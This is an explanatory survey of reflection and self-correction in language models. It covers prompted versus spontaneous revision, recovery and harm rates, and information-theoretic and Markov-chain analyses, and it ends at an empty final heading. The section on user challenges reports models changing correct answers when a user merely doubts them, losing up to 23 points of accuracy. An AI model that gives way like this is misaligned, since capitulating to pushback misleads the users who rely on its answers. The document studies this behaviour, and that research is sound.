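# Reflection in the reasoning of language models: spontaneous and prompted self-revision

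## What reflection means and how its effect is measured

In research on large language models, reflection means a model's reconsideration of reasoning it has already written. It can be spontaneous, as when a model breaks off in the middle of a calculation, writes "wait", and rechecks a step, or prompted, as when a person shows a model its own answer and tells it to look for mistakes. Researchers study both forms mostly on mathematics, code and factual questions, where a program can mark the answers, and they disagree about whether reflection improves those answers. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it comes from papers that use the same word for different things and from averages that don't show how revision changed individual answers.

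### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it takes all the text so far as input and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero the program always picks the most probable token, while at higher settings the same question can get different answers on different runs. This process never deletes text, so a wrong number stays in the model's input, and the model can revise it only by writing a replacement later.

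A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question. Google's PaLM 540B model imitated the examples and reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce a chain of thought without worked examples. A reasoning trace is one complete chain of thought from one run.

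A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are the best-known early examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the developers of R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, computed the reward with fixed rules that checked whether the answer was correct, the code ran and the format was right. During that training, the model began to write passages such as "Wait, let me reconsider", which the developers called an "aha moment".

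Such passages can fill much of a trace. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) split the traces of a small model from the R1 family at blank lines and labelled a step as reflection if it contained a phrase like "Wait" or "Let me check". Those steps took up 23.2 percent of the reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 35.9 percent on MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used a stricter definition, which required the model to visibly change its strategy partway through, and found such a shift in about 6 percent of traces. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also counted different events, because "reflection" can mean either checking a sum or abandoning an approach.

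### One problem, two kinds of revision

Spontaneous reflection is reconsideration that a model begins within its own reasoning, with no instruction or inserted text asking for it. Suppose a reasoning model is asked how many eggs are whole when a shop receives four boxes of 24 and finds nine broken. The model multiplies 4 by 24, writes 86, subtracts 9 and gets 77. Its trace then continues, "Wait, 4 times 20 is 80 and 4 times 4 is 16, so that makes 96." The model subtracts 9 again and gets the right answer, 87.

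Suppose another model makes the same slip and ends its response with 77. The user sends a second message asking it to check the answer and correct any mistakes. The model receives the question, its own solution and this request, and writes a new response. It may find the slip and answer 87, or it may repeat the multiplication, get 86 again and confirm 77. This is prompted revision, and the words that trigger it are the cue. A user who does not know the answer would have sent the same message if the first response had been 87, and the model might then have changed the right answer to a wrong one.

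### Who starts it, what arrives, where it happens

Papers on "self-correction" often fail to separate three questions: who starts the revision, whether the model receives new information before revising, and whether the revision happens inside one trace or in a new turn. The best-known procedures differ on these points.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used three prompts to have the same model write a draft, give feedback on it, and revise it. The feedback prompt included examples of feedback that pointed to a specific phrase and proposed a concrete action. The revision prompt included the model's earlier drafts and feedback. The model repeated the feedback and revision steps up to four times, stopping earlier if the feedback indicated that the output was good enough. In one example, the model drafted a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. In its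 feedback, it described this as slow and proposed the formula N(N+1)/2, which it used in the next draft.

In Self-Refine, a script starts every round of revision and the model provides all the criticism. The gains were large on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. Evaluators' preference for GPT-4's dialogue responses, for example, rose from 25.4 to 74.6 percent. On math word problems, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. The feedback step explains the small gain, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94 percent of the math solutions was that everything looked good. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* that the prompts for the first drafts were less informative, which makes the later drafts look better by comparison. A revision prompt that describes the task more fully gives the model new information, even if it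 contains nothing about the error.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave the model more information. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model uses the score and the record of the attempt to write a short lesson. A memory stores up to three lessons, and the actor tries the whole task again with access to them. The information available to the evaluator depends on the task. For programming, the model writes its own tests and the computer runs them. For tasks in a simulated household, one version uses a rule that treats an attempt as stuck if the same action gets the same response more than three times or if the attempt exceeds 30 actions. For HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compares the answer with the known correct one.

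That last signal is an oracle, meaning that it comes from the answer key and shows whether the model's answer was right. Other kinds of external feedback include test results, tool outputs and comments from people. The Reflexion agent never sees the correct answer to a HotpotQA question, but it does learn that its own answer was wrong, which is a lot of information. With the same signal available, adding the written lesson improved the result by 8 percentage points over showing the agent only its last attempt.

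A plain "Are you sure?" is close to the other extreme. The user starts the revision in a new turn and offers no facts. *Are You Sure?* (2023) tested this wording alongside firmer ones, including one in which the user reports that a teacher called the answer wrong. The teacher version makes a claim about correctness, true or false, whereas the bare question and a neutral request to look again make none. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) makes this point using formal theories of belief revision, in which an agent revises its beliefs when it receives information that conflicts with them. Giving a model its own answer supplies no such information.

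A revision can appear within a model's reasoning trace even when something outside the model started it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a program that detects the marker with which a reasoning model ends its thinking, blocks it, appends "Wait" to the trace, and lets the model continue. In their illustration, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and got three. The resulting trace looks exactly like spontaneous reflection, but the revision was prompted, because the program wrote "Wait". *Budget Internalization* (2026) applied the same technique to a recent small model, Qwen3.5-4B, discarding the final answer before reopening the trace.

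When a reasoning model pauses on its own, the model itself writes the "wait". This reflection is "spontaneous" in that the model needs no cue during the run, though its developers may have worked hard to train the habit. Zhao and colleagues, for example, deliberately trained models to alternate solutions and verifications in a single pass and to stop when a verification succeeds.

| Procedure | Who starts the revision | New information about the answer | Where it happens |
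|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | A script, after each draft | None from outside | New calls to the model |
| Reflexion | A script, after a failed attempt | Usually: a grade, a test result or a rule's verdict | A new attempt |
| "Are you sure?" | The user | None, beyond a hint of doubt | A new turn |
| Inserted "Wait" | A script | None | The same trace |
| A reasoning model's own pause | The model | None | The same trace |

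In another combination, a model runs code in the middle of its trace, reads the error message and revises its reasoning. It starts the revision itself and stays within the trace, but it gets new information. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore classifies methods by the source of feedback separately from their timing, which is either post-hoc or generation-time.

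Whether a model corrects an error can depend on where the error appears in the conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave models the question "What is 1 + 1?" together with the statement that the answer is 3. The example model corrected the statement when it was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when the same words were in the model's own response. Across 14 models without reasoning training, and on harder problems too, the models reached the right answer 64.5 percent less often on average when the error was in their own turn. A result about revision in a new turn therefore may not hold for revision inside a trace.

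### Two senses of "intrinsic"

The vocabulary changed as the models did. Self-Refine and Reflexion both appeared in March 2023 and reported large gains from prompting alone. Later results were negative. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy on reasoning tasks fell when models revised without outside feedback. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompted models could correct themselves using only their own feedback, except on a few unusually suitable tasks. From late 2024, o1 and then DeepSeek-R1 moved revision into the reasoning trace. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that adding another round of self-correction to such models brought little improvement and took much more time. By 2026 strong models reflect by default, so a model asked to check its answer has often already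 done so. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) suggests this as one reason why Gemini Pro, the strongest of the five models it tested, gained less than most from a second pass.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues defined intrinsic self-correction as a model trying to correct its responses without external feedback. They prompted the model three times, for an answer, a review of that answer, and a new answer. Kamoi and colleagues, Stav and colleagues, and Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, use "intrinsic" in the same way. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro instead call a shift intrinsic when the model makes it in the middle of its response without any intervention, and they class prompting as extrinsic, along with verifiers and tools. A second query that adds "Wait, we need to reconsider" is therefore intrinsic under Huang and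 colleagues' definition but extrinsic under d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's own experiments blur the distinction somewhat, because the task prompts already invited the model to reconsider.

This makes some disagreements look larger than they are. Stav and colleagues studied the effect of a second prompt and conclude that intrinsic self-correction can bring consistent gains on suitable tasks. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied pauses inside a trace and conclude that intrinsic shifts seldom improve accuracy, which is compatible with the first finding. When they added a cue, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent.

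That 8-point gain came from prompted revision without outside feedback, which Huang and colleagues found to be harmful. The conflict is hard to see because one paper calls this kind of revision "extrinsic" and the other calls it "intrinsic". The models, cues and problems all differed, so there are several possible explanations. One is starting accuracy, which can turn a gain into a loss by itself. GPT-4 began at 95.5 percent on GSM8K in the earlier experiments, while the small Qwen model in the later ones began at 32 percent.

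### Four outcomes and one identity

When answers are scored as right or wrong, revision changes accuracy only by correcting wrong answers or making right ones wrong. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong.

Suppose a model answers N questions and gets a fraction A of them right. It then has (1 − A) × N wrong answers, of which revision repairs the recovery rate R, and A × N right answers, of which revision spoils the harm rate H. Subtracting the spoiled answers from the repaired ones and dividing by N gives the identity that Zhang uses:

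change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Whether revision raises a model's accuracy depends on its starting accuracy as well as its recovery and harm rates. With a recovery rate of 30 percent and a harm rate of 5 percent, a model that starts at 60 percent accuracy gains 0.40 × 30 = 12 points and loses 0.60 × 5 = 3, for a net gain of 9 points. A model that starts at 95 percent gains only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points and loses 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, for a net loss of 3.25 points. Gains and losses cancel at a starting accuracy of A = R / (R + H), where R is the recovery rate and H is the harm rate. In this example, A is 30/35, or about 85.7 percent. A model at 95 percent accuracy has nineteen right answers for every wrong one, so revision improves its accuracy only if its recovery rate is more than nineteen times its harm rate.

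The same arithmetic applies to published counts. In the table below, the break-evens and some of the rates are calculated from each study's reported figures. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

| Model and task | Source | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change (points) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
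| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | Stav and colleagues | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | −0.5 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | +8.4 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | 9.7% | 7.2% | 62.0% | +0.5 | 10% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors, and the larger one changed a far smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it had so few errors to correct. On the crossword task, revision made most of the correct answers wrong and corrected few of the wrong ones, but accuracy rose slightly because nine in ten answers were wrong before revision.

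Claude Haiku's accuracy barely changed, but 26 percent of its answers switched between right and wrong. Stav and colleagues report that 13.25 percent of all answers went from right to wrong, which is 37.9 percent of the answers that had been right. The second figure is the harm rate, and comparing it with another paper's share of all answers would be seriously misleading.

The identity holds by definition and does not predict what a stronger model would do, because its rates are specific to a model, task and cue. A model that gets 95 percent of a test right has probably missed the hardest questions, and there is no reason to expect it to repair those mistakes as often as a weaker model repairs its easier ones.

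With an oracle, the procedure revises only the answers that the key marks wrong, as in Reflexion's HotpotQA experiments. It never changes a right answer, so the harm rate is zero by design and accuracy cannot fall.

Scoring rules can also create or suppress changes. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K before revision and the same 533 after. The model was asked to write KEEP or CHANGE, but in 432 cases it wrote neither clearly, so the scoring rule kept the old answer. In another run, with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 650 of the 1,319 first traces hit a token limit before the model had finished, so many of the "initial answers" came from incomplete reasoning.

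A model can have a high recovery rate without having found its mistakes. At temperatures above zero, a fresh attempt that ignored the first answer would also turn some wrong answers right and some right ones wrong. Kamoi and colleagues therefore treat whether revision improves on the first answer and whether it outperforms other methods as separate questions that need separate experiments.

Spontaneous reflection is harder to fit into this scheme because the model gives only one final answer. A researcher can treat an earlier candidate answer in the trace as the "before" answer. This works for the 77 in the egg problem, but not when a model rethinks a step before reaching any answer. Comparing traces with and without reflection doesn't isolate the effect of reflection because, as Yan and colleagues note, harder questions lead to both more reflection and more wrong answers.

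## What theory says about revising without new information

Even before researchers measure recovery and harm rates, theory might settle whether a model can gain anything by rereading its own answer. One argument is that it cannot, because the answer contains nothing the model didn't already have. The opposing argument is that recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding one.

### The information argument

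*Reflection or Re-Generation?* makes the pessimistic case in terms of information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty before it lands and none afterwards. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for someone who already knows certain other things. The paper defines the information gain of a revision as

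information gain = I(correct answer; revised answer | question, previous answer)

The model computes the revised answer from the question and the previous answer, with some randomness from sampling. The revision therefore gives no further information about the correct answer to someone who already has the question and the previous answer. The paper concludes that a model told to reflect is only generating another answer under slightly different conditions. A test result or a person's comment could add information that the question and the previous answer lack.

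Revision can improve an answer even when the model receives no new information. Suppose the task is to find the prime factors of 8,051. The number itself determines the answer, 83 × 97, so in the sense of information theory no uncertainty remains once the question has been asked. A model that first writes 81 × 99 and then corrects itself has solved the problem through further computation, without gaining any information. Information theory does not measure how much computation is needed to find an answer. The same reasoning applies to any mathematics problem with a definite answer.

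If the argument were a proof, it would also rule out gains from chain of thought. A model writes its intermediate steps from the question alone, so they add no information about the answer either. Yet they raised accuracy in the experiments of Wei and colleagues. Each token gives the model another round of computation and a place to store a partial result. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work on how such steps let transformers, the networks behind today's language models, solve a wider range of problems. People are also a counterexample, since the human annotators in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* improved on all three tasks although nobody told them whether the first answers were right.

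The argument is stronger when a fact is missing. If neither the question nor the model's training supplied the date of an obscure battle, rereading a wrong date will not produce the right one. The paper's film-rating task is an intermediate case. A review doesn't fully determine the score its writer gave, which limits how well any reader could predict that score. But a model's first guess may be well below that limit, and a more careful second reading could improve it.

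The paper reports "negative information gain" on the film ratings, but conditional mutual information cannot be negative. The paper's estimate can be, because it is a difference between two cross-entropies. For a question with a fixed set of answers, the researchers ran the model ten times and computed −log₂ p before and after revision, where p is the share of runs that gave the correct answer. If the model is right in eight of ten first attempts and six of ten revisions, the two values are 0.32 and 0.74 bits, so the estimated gain is −0.42. Going from six to eight would give +0.42, even though the conditional mutual information is zero in both cases. For ratings, the estimator uses the ratio of the squared errors instead.

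The paper acknowledges that these figures only restate changes in accuracy or squared error. A negative figure therefore means the answers got worse, and the theorem about information does not explain why. The theorem also does not rule out a positive estimate. In one of the paper's comparisons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8 percent on questions about the order of events when it saw its first answer and 53.0 percent when it answered afresh, a statistically significant gain that the paper overlooks.

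### How good a checker has to be

The factoring problem also illustrates the optimistic argument, because finding 83 and 97 takes a search but checking them takes only one multiplication. A model that can recognise a bad answer can throw it away and try again. Yu and colleagues worked out how reliable that recognition has to be.

In their simplified problem, a solution takes n steps. At each step the model proposes a correct continuation with probability μ and then labels its own proposal as right or wrong. If the label is "wrong", the model discards the proposal and makes another from the same point. Otherwise it moves on, and a single accepted mistake ruins the final answer. The checker can fail in two ways:

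- e₋ is the probability that it rejects a correct step.
- e₊ is the probability that it accepts an incorrect step.

The paper's main text writes these as joint probabilities, but the theorem is true only if they are shares of the correct steps and of the incorrect steps, which is how the proof uses them.

On any attempt, the model accepts a correct step with probability μ(1 − e₋) and an incorrect one with probability (1 − μ)e₊. In all other cases it tries again. The probability that the step it finally accepts is correct is therefore

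q = μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

Over n steps, checking changes accuracy from μⁿ to qⁿ. If retries are unlimited and μ, e₋ and e₊ are strictly between 0 and 1, the theorem shows that checking does not lower accuracy if and only if e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1, and that it leaves accuracy unchanged exactly when the sum is 1. This condition means that the checker is at least as likely to accept a correct step as an incorrect one. A checker that flips a coin therefore has no effect on accuracy, while one that is more likely to accept correct steps than incorrect ones improves it.

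The gains can be large. With μ = 0.8, e₋ = 0.3 and e₊ = 0.2, q is 0.56/0.60, or 93.3 percent. On a ten-step problem, accuracy rises from 10.7 to 50.2 percent, even though the checker rejects three in ten correct steps and uses no outside information. This takes more computation, because a successful solution requires about 17 proposals on average instead of ten.

This bound is generous partly because the theorem assumes every retry is equally likely to succeed. In practice, a model that has failed at a step several times may be unable to do it. Yu and colleagues derive a stricter condition for this case. Suppose μ starts at 0.8, e₊ never exceeds 0.2, and the chance of proposing and accepting a correct step falls by at most a tenth from one try to the next. Their formula guarantees an improvement only if e₋ starts below 14.4 percent, whereas the basic theorem allows anything below 80 percent.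 Much of that difference comes from the looseness of the formula, which gives 16 percent even when retries don't get worse, so checking may well help when e₋ starts above the guaranteed range.

To test the theory, Yu and colleagues trained very small transformers from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku, using symbols instead of natural language. During training, a program labelled sample steps as right or wrong, and the models learned to predict the labels. At test time they relied on their own predictions. The table shows results for multiplying numbers of up to six to eight digits, with one label per step.

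| Parameters | Accuracy without checking | Accuracy with checking | e₋ | e₊ | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 52.7% | 44.6% | 37.6% | 3.8% | 41.4% |
| 4 million | 56.9% | 62.2% | 23.6% | 2.4% | 26.0% |
| 16 million | 65.2% | 76.7% | 13.9% | 1.4% | 15.3% |

All three models satisfied the theorem's condition, but the smallest one lost 8 points. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how often it rejected correct steps. The test also departed from the theorem's assumptions in ways that make such rejections harmful. The models were limited to 64 steps, after which they continued without checking. They made their first proposal at temperature zero but retried at temperature one, so the replacement for a wrongly rejected step was a noisier sample. The checker ran at temperature zero, so it would probably reject the same correct step every time.

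The checker was also least reliable on the problems the model most often got wrong. On numbers of nine or ten digits, longer than any in training, the largest model rejected 86.4 percent of correct steps, and checking raised its accuracy only from 1.1 to 1.3 percent.

In another version, the model could also undo steps it had already accepted, going back to an earlier step after four rejections at one point. On the harder Sudoku puzzles, the largest model solved 46.9 percent without checking, 57.9 percent with simple retries and 70.7 percent with backtracking, when it labelled each cell separately. In multiplication, backtracking did slightly worse than simple retries. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily the model can detect a mistake later. A wrong Sudoku board can repeat a digit within a row, but a wrong running total looks like any other number, so the model can detect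 it only by redoing the earlier steps.

### Whether models check better than they produce

The theorem takes the checker's error rates as given. Whether a language model judges its own work better than chance is an empirical question. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Mind the Gap* by measuring what they call the generation-verification gap. In its simplest form, this is the accuracy of the answers a model keeps after judging its own output, minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 60 of 100 answers are right and the model keeps 54 of those along with 16 of the 40 wrong ones, the accuracy of the kept answers is 54/70, or 77.1 percent, and the gap is 17.1 percentage points.

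For a single question, this is the formula for q with only one step. The gap is positive when the model keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. Because the model doesn't rewrite anything, a positive gap shows that it has a usable signal about its errors, but not whether it could fix them.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. On factual questions the gap was close to zero. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5 percent correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. The information argument works for this kind of task because a model that never learned a fact has little to check its answer against.

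On small Sudoku puzzles, which are in principle much easier to check than to solve, only the largest models gained anything from checking their own answers. Qwen-2 72B gained 17 points over its initial accuracy of 8.8 percent. How easily an ideal algorithm can check an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model can. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning ability to check a Sudoku, and that they had probably seen more examples of checked mathematics than of checked Sudoku in training.

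Measured as a share of the possible improvement, the gap grew steadily with pretraining compute under some methods of judging. When the judge was held fixed, the gap shrank as the answering model got stronger, because its remaining errors were harder to spot. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current reasoning models check themselves, but a better model still has to find subtler mistakes.

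A model also has to be able to use a verdict once it has one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, proved that a transformer can do this in a simplified setting. The model's input contains several attempted answers to a regression problem, each with a score. For some choice of weights, the network's ordinary forward computation has the same effect as a step of gradient descent, the standard training method, towards the better-scored answers. One attention layer with two heads is enough for two attempts, and the construction needs N − 1 blocks for N attempts.

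This existence proof shows that the architecture permits correction when the scores are good, but not that ordinary training produces those weights or that a model can supply the scores itself. When Wang and colleagues replaced some of the scores with random numbers in a synthetic test, errors increased. When real models answered questions designed to reveal social bias, revision helped more in the categories where the model judged its own answers more accurately.

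### What happens when revision is repeated

Wang and colleagues also found that the bias answers improved for up to three rounds when the model received correct verdicts, but began to deteriorate after about one round when it used its own. Applying the identity for a single revision repeatedly shows how further rounds can level off or do harm. Suppose that every round has the same recovery rate R and harm rate H, and that an answer's chance of switching between right and wrong depends only on its current state. This is a two-state Markov chain. Accuracy tends to the break-even point, R / (R + H), and each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − R − H. With R = 0.3, H = 0.05 and a starting accuracy of 60 percent, the first three rounds give 69, 74.9 and 78.7 percent, and the limit is 85.7 percent. A model that starts at 95 percent falls towards the same limit. Individual answers keep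 changing even at the limit, where each round corrects about 4.3 percent of all answers and spoils as many.

A fresh attempt that ignores the previous answer is a special case. If a model gets a question right with probability p on every attempt, then R = p and H = 1 − p, and the limit is p. The model changes many answers, but its expected accuracy stays the same.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it over five rounds on a range of models and datasets. They estimated the rates from one round and used them to predict accuracy in the rest, and the predictions were close to the measured values. For Llama3-8B, the rates stayed nearly constant. When they gave the same model starting answers with accuracies from 0 to 100 percent, its accuracy ended up at the same level each time. On GSM8K, the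 prompt "Are you sure?" made the limit lower than the starting accuracy, so each further round lowered accuracy. With an oracle, H is zero, and the formula predicts that accuracy eventually reaches 100 percent.

Their experiments suited the theory well, because each round showed the language model only its latest answer. In a normal conversation it would also see its earlier answers, which could affect its chance of switching. The limit, which Yang and colleagues call an upper bound, applies to the rates measured with a particular model, prompt and set of questions. The formula doesn't restrict what those rates could be, so Yang and colleagues go too far when they write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction".

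The rates are also unlikely to stay constant when questions vary in difficulty, because revision repairs the easy errors first. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions are too hard for the model to ever get right. Of the other 80, it starts with 60 right and 20 wrong, and in each round it repairs 60 percent of the wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of the right ones. In the first round it repairs 12 of its 40 errors, so the overall recovery rate is 30 percent, as in the earlier example. The hard questions then make up a growing share of the remaining errors, and the recovery rate drops to 21 percent in the second round and 17 percent in the third.

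| Round | Accuracy with constant rates | Accuracy with 20 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 73.3% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 73.8% |

An estimate of the limit based only on the first round would be 12 points too high. One remedy is to model each question separately. Yang and colleagues do this in the first part of their derivation, and *MarkovScale* (2026) does it by giving each question its own starting probability.

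The harm rate can change too. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy usually levelled off after one or two rounds. In open-ended answers, harmful changes became more common as revisions accumulated and the text drifted from its original meaning. Multiple-choice answers drifted little, but the models rarely abandoned a wrong first choice.

On very hard problems, R can be smaller than H, and then most revised answers will be wrong however long the process runs. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) points out that the correct answer may still win a vote among many separate runs. If R = 0.1 and H = 0.2, for example, the share of correct runs approaches one third. That is enough to win if the wrong runs are spread over many different answers, but not if most of them make the same mistake.

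## Experiments that ask a model to revise its finished answer

Most measured recovery and harm rates come from two-pass experiments, in which a model answers a question and then revises its finished answer on request. A program grades both answers against an answer key, which the model never sees. Some researchers have the model revise immediately, while others ask it to critique its answer first.

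### The 2023 results

Huang and colleagues ran the version with a critique on GSM8K, HotpotQA and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), three datasets for which earlier papers had reported gains. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 questions from GSM8K and 1,221 from CommonSenseQA. To keep costs down, the researchers gave the other models 200 from each. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the review prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer."

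In one published example, a woman invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent guests, then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, and got nine bags and $18. After the review prompt, it removed the double subtraction and reached the right answer, $24. In a second example, about the price of yogurt, it started with the right answer and changed it after the review prompt.

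Across whole test sets the losses outweighed the gains. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | After one revision | After two | CommonSenseQA, first answer | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
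| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

On 100 questions from HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 fell from 26 to 25 percent and GPT-4 from 49 to 43 percent over two rounds.

Some of these losses are too small to mean much. GPT-4-Turbo got three fewer questions right on GSM8K and two fewer on CommonSenseQA, out of 200 each. But the drops for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 on CommonSenseQA are far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that set often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. On GSM8K, which has no answer options, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer through both rounds 74.7 percent of the time.

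### Where the earlier gains came from

Earlier papers had reported improvements of about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA from much the same prompts. Huang and colleagues traced the difference to the earlier experiments' use of an oracle, which stopped the revisions as soon as the answer was right. When they used an oracle too, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent on GSM8K and from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent on GSM8K and from 82.0 to 85.5 percent on CommonSenseQA.

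On multiple-choice questions, this rule would produce gains even if the model guessed. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options. A program that picked at random among the untried options after each wrong answer would correct half of all errors within two rounds, raising GPT-3.5 to 87.9 percent and GPT-4 to 91 percent. GPT-3.5 actually scored barely higher than this, and GPT-4 scored lower, presumably because it often kept its wrong answer.

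Apparent gains also came from Self-Refine's first prompts, which were less informative than its feedback prompts. One task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback prompt had the model look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they changed the first prompt to ask for all the words, the first drafts used 81.8 percent, and revision lowered this to 75.1 percent.

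Kamoi and colleagues drew a general standard from such cases. They argue that a test of whether revision improves answers must start from the "best-possible" first response, which the model writes with all the instructions and tools it will have during revision. Many well-known studies don't meet this standard. Researchers who had models remove harmful content from their own text often hadn't asked for harmless text in the first place. A method called RARR searched the web for evidence only at the revision stage, though the model could have used a search before answering. Running code only at the revision stage is acceptable, because the model has to write a program before anyone can run it.

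The survey finds that unaided revision works on only a few tasks, one of which is naming politicians born in New York. The model can turn its list into separate questions about each person, which are easier to answer than producing the whole list. Kamoi and colleagues also expect revision to work well when the requirements are easy to check, as in writing a sentence that contains five given words.

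According to the survey, negative results need as much care as positive ones, because a weak review prompt can make revision look worse than it is. Most studies of unaided revision had used simple prompts. The survey covers work only up to May 2024, before reasoning models appeared.

### Challenging an answer

Users who doubt an answer usually say so without asking for a critique. *Are You Sure?* tested how models respond to such doubts in 67,640 short conversations with ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro. In each conversation, the model answered a question from one of seven classification tasks, such as judging whether a summary was consistent with its source. A simulated user then challenged the answer in one of five ways, and asked for a final answer if the model's reply was unclear. The models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling explains little of the change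 in their answers.

On average, the models changed 46 percent of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy. The size of the loss depended heavily on the wording of the follow-up prompt.

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
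| A user with a PhD in linguistics disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| A teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

Under every wording, the models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so their reactions gave some indication of which answers were wrong, but not enough to make up for the many right answers they abandoned. The two plain questions are a better comparison with a neutral request to review than the firmer challenges, which assert that the answer is wrong.

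The loss of accuracy varied even more between models than between prompt wordings. Claude 1.3 lost 35 points on average, GPT-4 lost 6.4 and PaLM-Bison 5.5. To avoid measuring noise, the researchers left out any combination of model and task where the first answers were less than 5 points better than guessing. This also removed many of the settings where low starting accuracy leaves the most room for gains.

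The researchers then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 10,000 artificial conversations, half requiring it to correct a wrong answer and half requiring it to defend a right one. With the best mix of training data, its average loss fell from 9.5 to 3.8 points. On the three hardest tasks and three firmest challenges, none of which appeared in training, it still lost 12.9 points, down from 26.5. Training on a single task made the losses larger. A model that never changed an answer would lose nothing in this experiment, so a smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

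### Tasks where answers are easy to check

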